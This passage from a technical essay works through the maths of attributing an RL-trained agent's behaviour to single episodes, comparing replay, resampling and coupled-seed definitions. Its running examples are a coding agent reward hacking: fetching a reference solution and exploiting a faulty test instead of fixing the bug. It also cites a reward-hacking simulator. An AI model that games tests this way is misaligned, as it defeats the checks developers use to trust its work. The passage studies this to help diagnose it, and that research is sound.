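Here $x$ runs over the records in the minibatch, $g(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on record $x$ at the current parameters, and $H_j$ is the sum of the records' second-derivative matrices. $A$ represents the optimization effect and acts on the latest shift, $\Delta_{j-1}$. It is the same factor as in the replay derivative. $B$ represents the sampling effect and acts on $\Delta_0$, because the policy at the start of the round collected all of the round's data. $B$ is zero for the remaining steps of the round that contains $z^*$, since the data already exist.

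Hu and colleagues had stopped at a single round because we can't differentiate the act of drawing a random sample. Liu and colleagues get around this by differentiating its probability instead. Let $\beta$ be the parameters of the policy that collects the data. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\beta \sum_x P(x \mid \beta)\, g(x) = \sum_x P(x \mid \beta)\, g(x)\,\nabla_\beta \log P(x \mid \beta)^\top.$$

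This is the score-function identity. The right-hand side is an average over records that the current policy produces, so we can estimate it from a batch already in the log. Multiplying the estimate by the negative of the learning rate gives $B$. Reinforcement learning uses the same identity, with the reward in place of $g$, to get the policy gradient. Bottou and colleagues also arrived at that expression when they estimated the effects of tiny changes to the ad system.

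In the formula, the product of $\nabla\log P_t(x \mid \theta_t)$ and the shift is the relative change in the record's probability. A value of 0.03 means that the altered policy would produce this record about 3 percent more often. $B$ multiplies that number by the update the record causes. This gives more weight to the recorded attempts that the altered policy would make more often and less weight to the others. $B$ can't add an attempt that is missing from the batch, such as a new trick that only the altered policy would have found.

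The two effects mix as training goes on. Suppose there are two later rounds with one step each, and let the subscripts now number the rounds. The initial shift then gets multiplied by

$$(A_2 + B_2)(A_1 + B_1) = A_2A_1 + A_2B_1 + B_2A_1 + B_2B_1.$$

Only $A_2A_1$ is pure optimization, and the optimization-only version of RL-IF keeps just that term. In $A_2B_1$, the altered policy collects different data in the first round, and a later update passes on the effects of that change. So the sampling effect, as a quantity, includes a good deal of ordinary learning from the changed data.

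RL-IF and Rege's decomposition agree closely when updates are small. Then $V_{s+1}(z) - V_s$ is roughly the change in the target from one update on $z$, relative to the average update, and substituting this into $\Xi_s$ gives $\nabla F^\top B\,\Gamma_s$ on average. The two can disagree when updates are large. Rege's decomposition averages over whole futures, including some where the agent discovers a cheat and some where it never does. RL-IF extrapolates from the one path in the log, and the effect of a small change to that path may be a poor guide to whether the agent would discover the cheat.

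### Replacing the rollout's probability with the action's

To compute $B$, we need the probability of a record under the policy. This is the probability of reaching the state multiplied by the probability of taking the action there, so its log-gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\log P_t\big((s,a) \mid \theta_t\big) = \nabla\log d_t(s) + \nabla\log \pi_{\theta_t}(a \mid s),$$

where $d_t(s)$ is the probability of the state. Liu and colleagues keep only the second part in practice. It is easy to compute from the policy, whereas the first depends on everything the agent might have done beforehand.

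What gets lost is the removal's effect on which situations the agent reaches. Suppose that the coding agent needs ten commands to get a reference solution from GitHub, and that the altered policy is 2 percent less likely to take each step. It then completes the sequence about 18 percent less often, but the record of the final command shows a change of only 2 percent. For a complete episode, we would add up the log-gradients of all its actions. (The environment's own responses drop out, because their probabilities don't depend on the parameters once we know what the agent did.)

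The part the approximation omits can be positive or negative, and the changes at different steps may partly cancel. But the steps of a practiced trick probably become more or less likely together, and the approximation then underestimates the sampling effect. This error can be largest in long episodes, so I would be cautious about concluding from this version of $B$ that sampling matters little for an agent that takes a hundred turns per attempt.

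### Letting the data respond for a limited time

Rege also defines a family of targets between expected replay and resampled retraining. For the first $L$ rounds after episode $t$, the altered policy determines which episodes occur. After that, episodes follow the probabilities they would have had in an unaltered run with the same history so far. If $\theta_s^{w}$ is the policy that gave episode $t$ weight $w$ and then learned from the continuation up to round $s$, the probability of a continuation is

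$$Q^{L}_w(c \mid h) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{t+L} K_s\big(z_s \mid \theta_s^{w}, z_{1:s-1}\big)\prod_{s=t+L+1}^{T} K_s\big(z_s \mid \theta_s^{1}, z_{1:s-1}\big).$$

When $L = 0$, the first product is empty, the removal does not affect the data, and we get expected replay. When $L = T - t$, the second product is empty, and we get resampled retraining.

One could run this as an experiment with two copies of the agent, one that skipped episode $t$ and one that learned from it. The copy that skipped it makes all the attempts for the first $L$ rounds, then the other copy takes over. Both copies learn from every attempt, and at the end we measure the target on the copy that skipped the episode. Because that copy keeps learning throughout, a small $L$ limits only how long its behavior shapes the data. After the switch, it learns from attempts it didn't make, so the mismatch in PPO's probability ratios returns.

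For small changes in weight, the depth-$L$ influence is exactly expected replay plus the expected contributions $\Xi_s$ of the first $L$ rounds. The error at any depth is the sum of the contributions left out. Raising $L$ by one adds the contribution of one more round, so an investigator can raise it step by step to see when an episode's effect on later data begins to matter. If the score levels off after three rounds, the episode mattered mostly through what the agent tried in those rounds, unless later contributions cancel. In a real system, each round would be a batch.

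Rege interprets the single-round scores of Hu and colleagues as practical stand-ins for a target with small $L$, measured at a nearby checkpoint. But a target with small $L$ still measures the final policy, after all the later learning, while a score at a nearby checkpoint also leaves that learning out. For the first successful cheat, the score at $L = 0$ can be close to zero, because an agent that learned the trick keeps supplying cheats for the altered policy to learn from. The score can grow as $L$ increases and more of the attempts come from an agent that never learned from that first success.

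## Which random choices should be held fixed, and which averaged over?

Single retrainings of the toy agent put the first cheat's effect at 0.11 or 0.34, and the average over retrainings is about 0.20. Each single estimate depends on chance in a run that wasn't part of the model's actual history. That holds even for an investigator with one misbehaving model, who may feel that an average over other possible runs misses the point because only one run produced that model.

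### Three meanings of "the effect over seeds"

Let $\xi$ stand for all the random numbers that a training run uses. Let $F_w(\xi)$ be the target's value at the end of the run that uses those numbers and gives episode $t$ the weight $w$. The narrowest comparison uses coupled seeds, so that both runs receive the same random numbers:

$$\Delta^{\text{pair}}_t(\xi) = F_1(\xi) - F_0(\xi).$$

This involves no averaging. It compares the actual model with one particular alternative. If we average it over the random numbers that come after the prefix $h$, we get the prefix effect,

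$$\Delta^{\text{res}}_t(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[F_1(\xi) - F_0(\xi) \,\big|\, h\big],$$

which is the conditional target that Rege defines. It keeps the luck that led up to the episode and averages over the luck that followed.

We can also average over whole runs:

$$\Delta^{\text{slot}}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[F_1(\xi) - F_0(\xi)\big].$$

This is Rege's slot-level influence, which no longer concerns one particular attempt. To keep asking about cheating, we have to replace the occurrence with a type of episode $C$, such as any attempt that fetches the reference solution:

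$$\Delta^{\text{type}}_C = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F^{-C}(\xi)\big].$$

Here $F^{-C}$ is the target's value if the model learns nothing from any episode of type $C$. A variant skips only the first such episode in each run, which is closer to a question about the first cheat. Both versions need a rule for what counts as fetching, and the answer will depend on how the rule treats borderline attempts.

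The toy run gives a different number for each quantity:

| Quantity | What the two sides share | Effect in the toy run |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled difference | The prefix and all later random numbers | 0.11 or 0.34 |
| Prefix effect | The prefix | 0.20 |
| Slot effect, first position | The starting policy | 0.10 |
| Type effect, first fetch of each run | The starting policy | 0.16 |
| Type effect, every fetch | The starting policy | 0.21 |

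The slot effect is half the prefix effect because the agent's first attempt is honest in half of all new runs. An honest first attempt earns no reward and doesn't change the policy, so removing it makes no difference.

### The case for asking about one model

Ilyas and Engstrom argue for the single run. If training twice on the same data gives two different models, then no function of the data can predict the difference between them. Let $f(w)$ be the measured behavior of a model trained on a dataset with weights $w$, and let $\hat f(w)$ be a prediction of it. The expected squared error has two parts:

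$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

A perfect prediction of the average would bring the first part to zero. The second part is the variance between training runs, which no attribution method can reduce. In Nautiyal's three runs with different seeds, the rate of the planted habit had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so even an exact prediction of the average would miss a typical run by about that much.

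Ilyas and Engstrom remove the irreducible part by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. The trained model then depends only on how much weight each training example gets. Their method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of the model's behavior with respect to each of these weights. They tested it by deleting random 1 percent subsets of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the measured losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate when they deleted larger shares, up to 20 percent.

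They also point out that the single-model question is harder. Averaging its answers over every seed gives the usual effect over seeds, but the answer for a specific model can't be recovered from that average.

An earlier method also tied attribution to one run. Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, recorded how much each example changed each weight of a network during training. To explain a decision, they looked up the example that most changed the most active weight. They expected a different list of responsible examples every time they retrained on the same data, and considered this a strength. Their score measures how far an example moved a weight, but doesn't compare the model with one trained without that example.

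MAGIC assumes the data are fixed in advance. In a training loop, fixing the seeds fixes only the random numbers, which the policy then turns into episodes. The averaging argument still holds for complete removals, because averaging the coupled difference over everything after the prefix gives exactly the prefix effect.

It fails for derivatives, which are what MAGIC computes. Suppose the toy agent makes its second choice by drawing a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and fetching if $u$ is below $p$. A tiny change in the first episode's weight moves $p$ slightly, and the choice changes only if $u$ lies between the old and new values of $p$. For almost every $u$, the second episode stays the same, so the derivative with fixed random numbers is the replay derivative. Averaging it over $u$ gives only expected replay, 0.132 of the full 0.154. The rest is the sampling effect, which comes from the rare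 values of $u$ at which the choice flips and the outcome jumps. An exact single-run derivative misses this effect completely, however many seeds it is averaged over. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to respond smoothly to the weights, which fails when a policy picks discrete tokens with fixed random numbers.

### Changes that an average can miss

Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree that randomness matters but draw a different lesson from it. They treat training as a draw from a distribution of models, and ask how that distribution changes when an example is removed. Let $X$ be the measurement on a model trained with the example and $Y$ the measurement on a model trained without it. They define three kinds of influence:

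- Mean influence is $\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$, the usual average effect.
- Variance influence is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$, which is positive if outcomes vary more without the example.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance $W_2$ between the two distributions. For a single-number target, we line up the outcomes on each side from lowest to highest and take the root-mean-square gap between them:

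$$W_2(X,Y) = \Big(\int_0^1 \big(Q_X(q) - Q_Y(q)\big)^2\,dq\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $Q(q)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the outcomes fall.

Their first demonstration fits a curve to a small set of artificial points. Point 30 had the largest mean influence on the prediction at a chosen test input. Point 31 had only a modest mean influence but the largest Wasserstein influence, because predictions varied much more across models trained without it. In a second demonstration, on the MNIST handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick examples whose removal should reduce the variance of a measurement while barely changing its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

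They also ranked random removals by their measured effects after retraining. The top tenth by mean influence shared about half its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein influence. The overlap between mean and variance influence was 8 percent in one setting and 11 percent in another, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since they estimated each variance from 50 training runs, which leaves an error of roughly 20 percent. But the curve-fitting result doesn't depend on these rankings, and it is enough to show that a removal can cause a large change even when its mean effect is small.

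All of these datasets were fixed, but the definitions also apply to the outcomes that follow a prefix. In the toy run, the final probability of fetching has a standard deviation of 0.05 if the agent learns from the first cheat and 0.12 if it doesn't. So besides raising the average, learning from that cheat made the outcome more predictable.

A developer may care most about whether cheating passes some limit. For a limit $c$, the relevant effect is

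$$\Delta^{>c}_t(h) = P(F > c \mid h, w_t = 1) - P(F > c \mid h, w_t = 0).$$

Suppose that if the agent learns from a particular attempt, it ends up cheating on 90 percent of tasks in a tenth of the possible continuations of training, and on no tasks in the rest. If it doesn't learn from the attempt, it always ends up cheating on 9 percent of tasks. The average is 9 percent either way, so the mean effect is zero. But learning from the attempt raises the chance of a model that cheats on more than half its tasks from 0 to 10 percent.

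The size of the effect can depend heavily on the limit. In the toy run, learning from the first fetch raises the chance of ending above 0.7 from 50 to 100 percent, and the chance of ending above 0.8 from 0 to 73 percent. Each of these is a prefix effect whose target equals 1 above the limit and 0 below it, so estimating it needs no new theory, though it can take many more runs if the outcome is rare.

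### One policy, several counterfactuals

Means, variances, Wasserstein distances and threshold probabilities all compare two separate collections of outcomes. A coupled difference also needs a rule that pairs each outcome in one collection with an outcome in the other, and the policy's probabilities don't determine that rule.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes. Here it is with the outcomes as four commands the coding agent might run next:

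| Command | Actual policy | Altered policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Inverse transform sampling, a common method, lays the commands end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a random number lands. Suppose the actual agent chose B. If the commands are in the order A, B, C, D, its random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the altered policy, C occupies that stretch, so the altered agent would have run C. If the order is A, B, D, C, the actual agent still chooses B for the same random numbers, but the altered agent would have run D. Both orders give every command the correct probability under both policies, so we can't learn which counterfactual is right from data on how often the agents choose each command, however much we collect.

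The switch from B to C looks strange, since C became less likely and B didn't. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that rules it out, called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the choice can't switch from B to another command unless that command's probability has risen relative to B's. They show that one sampling method, Gumbel-max, always satisfies it. Gumbel-max adds independent random noise $g_v$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each option's log-probability and takes the largest total:

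$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_v \,\{\log \pi(v) + g_v\}.$$

The default sampler in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, works this way, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

Stability determines the answer when there are only two options, but with more options, stable samplers can disagree. Stability also doesn't rule out every odd result. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give a small example in which an outcome was possible but didn't happen. Under Gumbel-max, its probability in the counterfactual situation rises from 0.60 to 0.65, as if its failure to occur were evidence for it. An extra assumption that they find reasonable keeps the probability at 0.60, while without any assumptions it could be anything from 0 to 1. Such wide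 ranges compound over many steps. Their follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. An investigator who estimates outcomes from a handful of retrainings would face both the wide ranges and the estimation errors.

In the toy run, before the second episode, the average effect of the first is 0.20 under every coupling. If we also condition on the actual agent having fetched in the second episode, the average depends on how often the altered agent would have fetched in the same circumstances. It is 0.19 if the coupling makes the two agents' choices match as often as possible, 0.23 if their draws are independent, and 0.27 if the coupling makes their choices differ as often as possible.

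The range can be much wider for a question like "did this model cross the limit because of that episode?" Suppose that 60 percent of continuations cross the limit if the model learns from the episode, and 40 percent if it doesn't. Of the runs that crossed with the episode, anywhere from one third to all could have stayed below the limit without it. Causal inference researchers call this share the probability of necessity, and Oberst and Sontag stress that experiments can't determine it without further assumptions.

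Training code, unlike a patient's body, contains a definite sampler, which an investigator could in principle run to find out what it would have chosen. The single-run counterfactual is therefore well defined for a given piece of software. But the answer might change if an engineer reordered the vocabulary, and it is hard to see why the order of the vocabulary should affect whether an attempt taught the model to cheat.

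Coupling is easier to defend as a way to save computation. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove, for two language models answering test questions, that shared random numbers leave the average difference in scores unchanged and alter only its variance. The same algebra applies to two training runs:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[F_1(\xi) - F_0(\xi')\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[F_1(\xi) - F_0(\xi)\big] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[F_1(\xi), F_0(\xi)\big],$$

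where $\xi'$ is a separate set of random numbers. If the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together, coupled pairs give a more precise estimate. In the toy run, coupling removes 44 percent of the variance, so an investigator needs 44 percent fewer pairs. For two Llama models answering computer science questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40 percent fewer samples, and for more similar models up to 75 percent fewer. For very different models, coupling made essentially no difference.

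They also found that coupling can change the result of a comparison that counts wins. With independent random numbers, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place, but with shared ones the original alone came first. A claim such as "the episode increased cheating in 87 percent of seeds" also depends on coupling, since the figure in the toy run is 87 percent with independent draws and 100 percent with coupled ones.

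### How coupled runs drift apart

Starting two runs from the same seed doesn't keep their random numbers aligned for long. If all sampling draws from one stream of numbers and the altered agent writes one extra token, every later token receives a number that a different token used in the actual run. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for text regenerated from an edited beginning. Its method stores the random number generator's state at every token and restores it at the same position in the new text. For a training run, we could derive each random number from a label that gives the training round, task, attempt and token position. An extra token in one attempt would then leave the other attempts' numbers unchanged.

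If the log contains the text but not the generator's states, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) is a partial remedy. It infers noise that could have produced the observed text and reuses that noise with an altered model. The inferred noise may not be the actual noise, and the method assumes Gumbel-max sampling. It also favors what actually happened, because counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the observed token, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out.

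Even when both runs use the same random numbers at each position, the texts diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The story stayed the same for a few sentences, then changed and ended happily instead of sadly. Deleting the word "trusty" before "ship" also changed the ending. Across 2,000 prompts, reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did, and Gumbel-max kept it closer than inverse transform sampling did.

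A coding agent has more ways to diverge, because one different command returns different output and changes the context for every later turn. The number of tokens in a batch also makes some divergence almost certain. Suppose removing an episode shifts the probabilities at each token by only one part in 100,000, and the next batch has 500 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Even with a sampler that makes both runs pick the same token as often as possible at each step, about 48 of the 500 attempts would diverge. The next update would then use partly different data, and the gap between the runs would probably grow.

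So coupling should reduce computation most for effects that appear soon after the episode, and over a long run it may not reduce it at all. Independent seeds still work, but they can require many training runs. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds of independent seeds to get a correlation of about 0.9 between the predicted and measured effects of removing single examples. With few seeds, the correlation was close to zero. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining works but is noisy.

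### Repeating a run exactly

A coupled comparison also assumes that the computer adds no randomness, which is often false on graphics processors. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the sampler picks.

For language models, the order often depends on how many requests the server handles at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in supposedly deterministic outputs to this cause in September 2025. The company wrote batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that give a request the same result whatever else is in its batch. A model with eight billion parameters then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5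 percent. The company also worked with the open-source project slime to make reinforcement learning runs fully reproducible.

Batch invariance matters more for counterfactuals than for repeating the actual run. Repetition only requires that the same batches give the same results. In the run with the episode removed, some attempts are longer or shorter, so the batches differ. Without batch invariance, that difference alone could change an attempt that removing the episode would otherwise have left untouched.

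According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), nondeterminism in training typically arises because the order in which numbers are added varies between runs, and DeepSeek built deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. The software that generates episodes and the software that trains on them may also compute different probabilities for the same token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that make the two programs agree bit for bit, even when they split the model across different numbers of processors.

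The slowdown from deterministic inference has shrunk quickly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the extra time per output token to between 4 and 17 percent, whereas the deterministic modes of two popular inference engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard settings. In its reinforcement learning setup, the trainer matched the probability of every generated token exactly, and generating episodes took 3 percent longer per token. A GRPO run at reduced numerical precision stayed stable with the system but collapsed without it.

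These methods target language models. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), there is no known equivalent fix that has been evaluated for models that generate images. A software update can also easily break reproducibility. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) warns that the usual tests for automatically written kernels check whether results are numerically close to a reference, which doesn't establish that the results are identical across batches.

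If training is exactly reproducible, an investigator can rerun it with nothing removed and check that the same model comes out. Any difference after removing an episode must then come from the removal. That difference may still have little to do with what the policy learned from the episode, because removing an unrelated attempt also changes the parameters slightly, which can be enough to change a sampled token and alter the rest of the run. A useful control is to remove several ordinary attempts from the same batch, one at a time. If the final rate of cheating changes about as much each time, the coupled difference for the first cheat mostly reflects how sensitive the run was to small disturbances and provides very little information about that cheat.

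## How far can the definitions disagree about the same episode?

In the two-episode toy run, the measured effect of the first cheat ranged from 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the definition. That agent already cheated half the time, so it was likely to cheat again soon whether or not it learned from the first attempt. The definitions can disagree much more about an exploit that the agent rarely tries.

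### One run under every definition

Suppose a coding agent trains on a task with a faulty test, which it can pass without fixing the bug. In each episode it exploits the test with probability $p$ and otherwise works honestly. The value of $p$ starts at 0.1. Each exploit moves it halfway to 1, and honest episodes leave it unchanged. Training lasts three rounds of one episode each. In the recorded run the agent exploited the test every time, so $p$ rose to 0.55, then 0.775, then 0.8875. The target is the final $p$, and we remove the first episode.

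The agent uses a standard learning rule, $\Delta p = \alpha\, r\,(y - p)$, where $y$ is 1 for one action and 0 for the other, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Here $\alpha = 1/2$, and the reward is 1 for an exploit and 0 for honest work. Williams (1992) shows in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that this rule, already known as linear reward-inaction, belongs to his REINFORCE family, whose average update never points away from higher expected reward.

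A more elaborate model of the same form describes real training well. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) simulate reward hacking by drawing behaviors from the current probabilities and then shifting those probabilities according to what was drawn. They fitted the simulator to 10 training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. They then used it to predict the first step at which at least half of the attempts would be hacks in eight unseen training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median was off by 11.3 percent on average. Using five real runs to predict five others of the same setup gave a larger error, 23.5 percent, so chance matters a great deal in real runs too. Unlike the three-round example, the simulator also lets an outcome on one task change behavior on others.

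#### Replaying the log

If the agent learns nothing from the first exploit but replays the other two, $p$ goes from 0.1 to 0.55 to 0.775. The effect under fixed-history replay is $0.8875 - 0.775 = 0.1125$.

Right after the first update, the two policies differ by 0.45. Each later exploit moves both policies halfway to 1, which halves the difference, first to 0.225 and then to 0.1125. An honest episode would have left the difference unchanged. The first exploit therefore gets its lowest possible replay score only when the agent exploited the test in every later episode.

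#### Averaging over futures

Four continuations could have followed the first episode:

| Rounds 2 and 3 | Probability with learning | Probability without | Final $p$ with learning | Final $p$ without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, exploit | 0.42625 | 0.055 | 0.8875 | 0.775 | 0.1125 |
| Exploit, honest | 0.12375 | 0.045 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| Honest, exploit | 0.2475 | 0.09 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
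| Honest, honest | 0.2025 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

"With learning" means that the agent learned from the first exploit. To average the replay effect over the futures of the unaltered run, we weight the differences by the probabilities with learning:

$$0.42625(0.1125) + 0.12375(0.225) + 0.2475(0.225) + 0.2025(0.45) = 0.223.$$

This is about twice the replay effect of the actual log, because most of the other futures contain fewer exploits and so preserve more of the initial difference.

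For resampled retraining, each policy gets its own probabilities. With learning, the final $p$ averages

$$0.42625(0.8875) + 0.12375(0.775) + 0.2475(0.775) + 0.2025(0.55) = 0.7774,$$

and without learning it averages

$$0.055(0.775) + 0.045(0.55) + 0.09(0.55) + 0.81(0.1) = 0.1979.$$

The effect is 0.580. An agent that learned nothing from the first exploit has an 81 percent chance of working honestly in both remaining rounds, which would leave its policy unchanged. Replay instead gives it two exploits that it would have produced only 5.5 percent of the time.

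The change in futures adds 0.357 to the 0.223 from averaged replay. If we instead run both policies through the futures that the agent without the lesson would produce, the average difference is 0.401, and the change in futures adds only 0.178. Which part is larger therefore depends on the order of the split, whereas in the two-episode run the order moved each part by only about 0.02.

Averaged replay corresponds to the natural direct effect described in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). Pearl considers a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin that may itself affect the disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the effect it would have if each patient took whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Similarly, averaged replay runs both policies through the futures that one of them would produce. Pearl notes that standard experiments generally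 can't estimate the natural effect, because they would have to test the same patients both with and without the drug. A training loop avoids this problem because we can save two copies of a policy and train one on episodes that the other collected.

#### Starting from the actual model

An investigator might subtract the average result of retraining from the result for the actual final policy, which gives $0.8875 - 0.1979 = 0.690$. This exceeds 0.580 by 0.110 because the recorded run, purely through luck after the first episode, ended that far above the average for runs that learned from the first exploit.

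With coupled seeds, the effect depends on the later random draws. Each draw is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent exploits if it is below $p$. If the two later draws were 0.30 and 0.60, the actual agent exploited both times, because 0.30 is below 0.55 and 0.60 is below 0.775. It ends at 0.8875. The altered agent still has $p = 0.1$, so it works honestly both times and ends at 0.1. The effect is the difference, 0.7875.

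If the draws were 0.05 and 0.60, the actual run would be the same. But 0.05 is low enough for the altered agent to exploit the test in round 2 as well, which raises its probability of exploiting to 0.55. Because 0.60 is just too high for a second exploit, the probability stays at 0.55, and the effect is 0.3375.

We can't tell which draws occurred from a log of only actions and rewards. Given the recorded exploits, the coupled effect is 0.7875 with probability 0.71, 0.3375 with probability 0.16, and 0.1125 with probability 0.13. Its average is 0.629, which is less than 0.690 because the actual agent exploited the test when the draws were low, and low draws also make an exploit more likely in the altered run.

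#### Averaging over whole runs

Suppose we restart training many times and always skip the first update. In 90 percent of these runs the first episode is honest, so skipping it makes no difference. In the other 10 percent, skipping it makes an average difference of 0.580. The average effect across all runs is therefore $0.1 \times 0.580 = 0.058$.

If we instead skip the first exploit in each run, whenever it occurs, the average final $p$ falls from 0.256 to 0.114, an effect of 0.142. If we skip every exploit, $p$ stays at 0.1 and the effect is 0.156.

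| Definition | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history replay | 0.8875 − 0.775 | 0.1125 |
| Replay averaged over the unaltered run's futures | Weighted average of differences from 0.1125 to 0.45 | 0.223 |
| Resampled retraining, averaged from the prefix | 0.7774 − 0.1979 | 0.580 |
| Actual policy minus average retraining | 0.8875 − 0.1979 | 0.690 |
| Coupled seeds, later draws 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.8875 − 0.1 | 0.7875 |
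| Coupled seeds, later draws 0.05 and 0.60 | 0.8875 − 0.55 | 0.3375 |
| First update skipped, averaged over whole runs | 0.2558 − 0.1979 | 0.058 |
| First exploit of each run skipped | 0.2558 − 0.1138 | 0.142 |
| Every exploit skipped | 0.2558 − 0.1 | 0.156 |

The largest number is almost 14 times the smallest, and none of them contains any estimation error. Even among definitions that concern this particular episode, the effect ranges from 0.1125 to 0.7875.

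The definitions can disagree even more when the target has a threshold. Deng and colleagues treat hacking as dominant once it makes up at least half of the attempts, so suppose the target is whether the final $p$ is at least 0.5. Under fixed-history replay, the replayed policy ends at 0.775, which is above the threshold, so the first exploit had no effect. Averaged replay gives an effect of 0.20. Under resampled retraining, the agent always ends above the threshold if it learned from the first exploit, but only 19 percent of the time if it didn't, so the effect is 0.81.

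### When the definitions disagree about the sign

In all of these calculations, learning from the first exploit raised the tendency to exploit the test or left it unchanged. Rege proves that replay and resampling can also disagree about the direction of an effect. His example is a two-armed bandit with two rounds, and the target is the final probability of choosing arm 1. The learning rule is the one from the two-episode toy run, which divides each step in the log-odds by the probability of the chosen arm (importance weighting).

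Arm 1 starts with probability 1/4, a log-odds of $-\ln 3$. The agent pulls it first and gets a reward. The first learning rate is $(\ln 3)/4$, and dividing it by 1/4 gives a step of $\ln 3$, which raises the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 1/2. In the second round, the learning rate is 1.5, arm 1 gives a reward every time, and arm 0 gives one 95 percent of the time. The first reward therefore came from the better arm, so we would expect it to make the final policy favor that arm more.

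Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 again. The policy that learned from the first reward takes a step of $1.5/0.5 = 3$ and ends at a probability of 0.953. A replayed policy that skipped the first update is still at 1/4, so its step is $1.5/0.25 = 6$. This moves its log-odds from −1.10 to 4.90, which is a probability of 0.993. Replay therefore gives the first reward an effect of −0.040. The effect is negative because a less probable action gets a larger step, which here more than makes up for the replayed policy's lower starting point.

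For small changes in weight, this follows from the factor by which each later update multiplies an earlier push. On the log-odds scale, a rewarded second pull of arm 1 multiplies the push by

$$1 - \eta_2\,\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $\eta_2$ is the second learning rate and $p$ is the probability of arm 1 before that pull. In the two-episode run this came to 0.82. Here it is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the second update halves the push and reverses it. A rewarded pull of arm 0 has the same factor at $p = 1/2$. The first reward made arm 0 less likely, so a reward for arm 0 now produces a bigger step away from arm 1.

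Before the second round, the first update raises the probability of arm 1 at a rate of 0.275 per unit of weight. An unrewarded second pull, which happens only 2.5 percent of the time, leaves that rate unchanged. A rewarded pull of either arm changes the rate to about −0.025. The average over the second round is $0.025(0.275) - 0.975(0.025)$, or about −0.017. Measured by expected replay, learning from a reward for the better arm slightly lowered the final probability of choosing it.

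Resampling adds the effect of the change in what the agent does next. The first reward makes a second pull of arm 1 more likely, again at a rate of 0.275. The final probability of arm 1 is 0.953 if the second pull is arm 1 and averages 0.070 if it is arm 0. The change in the second pull therefore contributes $0.275 \times (0.953 - 0.070) = 0.242$, and the total is about +0.225.

Rege's closed forms give the same numbers. Let $\mu_0$ be the probability that arm 0 pays, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $k = (\eta_2 - 1)/\cosh^2 \eta_2$. Then

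$$\text{expected replay} = \frac{\ln 3}{8}\big[(1-\mu_0) - (1+\mu_0)\,k\big],$$

$$\text{resampling} = \frac{\ln 3}{4}\Big[(1+\mu_0)\,\sigma(2\eta_2) - \mu_0 - \frac{1+\mu_0}{2}\,k\Big].$$

With $\mu_0 = 0.95$ and $\eta_2 = 1.5$, $k$ is 0.0904, and the formulas give −0.0173 and +0.2251. These are rates for a small change in weight. If we remove the first update completely, the signs still differ: expected replay gives −0.012 and resampling gives +0.223.

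The theorem is sound, and it holds because the importance-weighted step shrinks as the chosen arm becomes more likely. Rege's main text instead attributes the result to a self-correction that replay leaves out, in which the learner pulls the worse arm, gets a zero reward, and therefore moves toward the better arm. But his update rule multiplies the step by the reward, so a zero reward leaves the policy unchanged. His proof also starts from a reward of 1, not 0.

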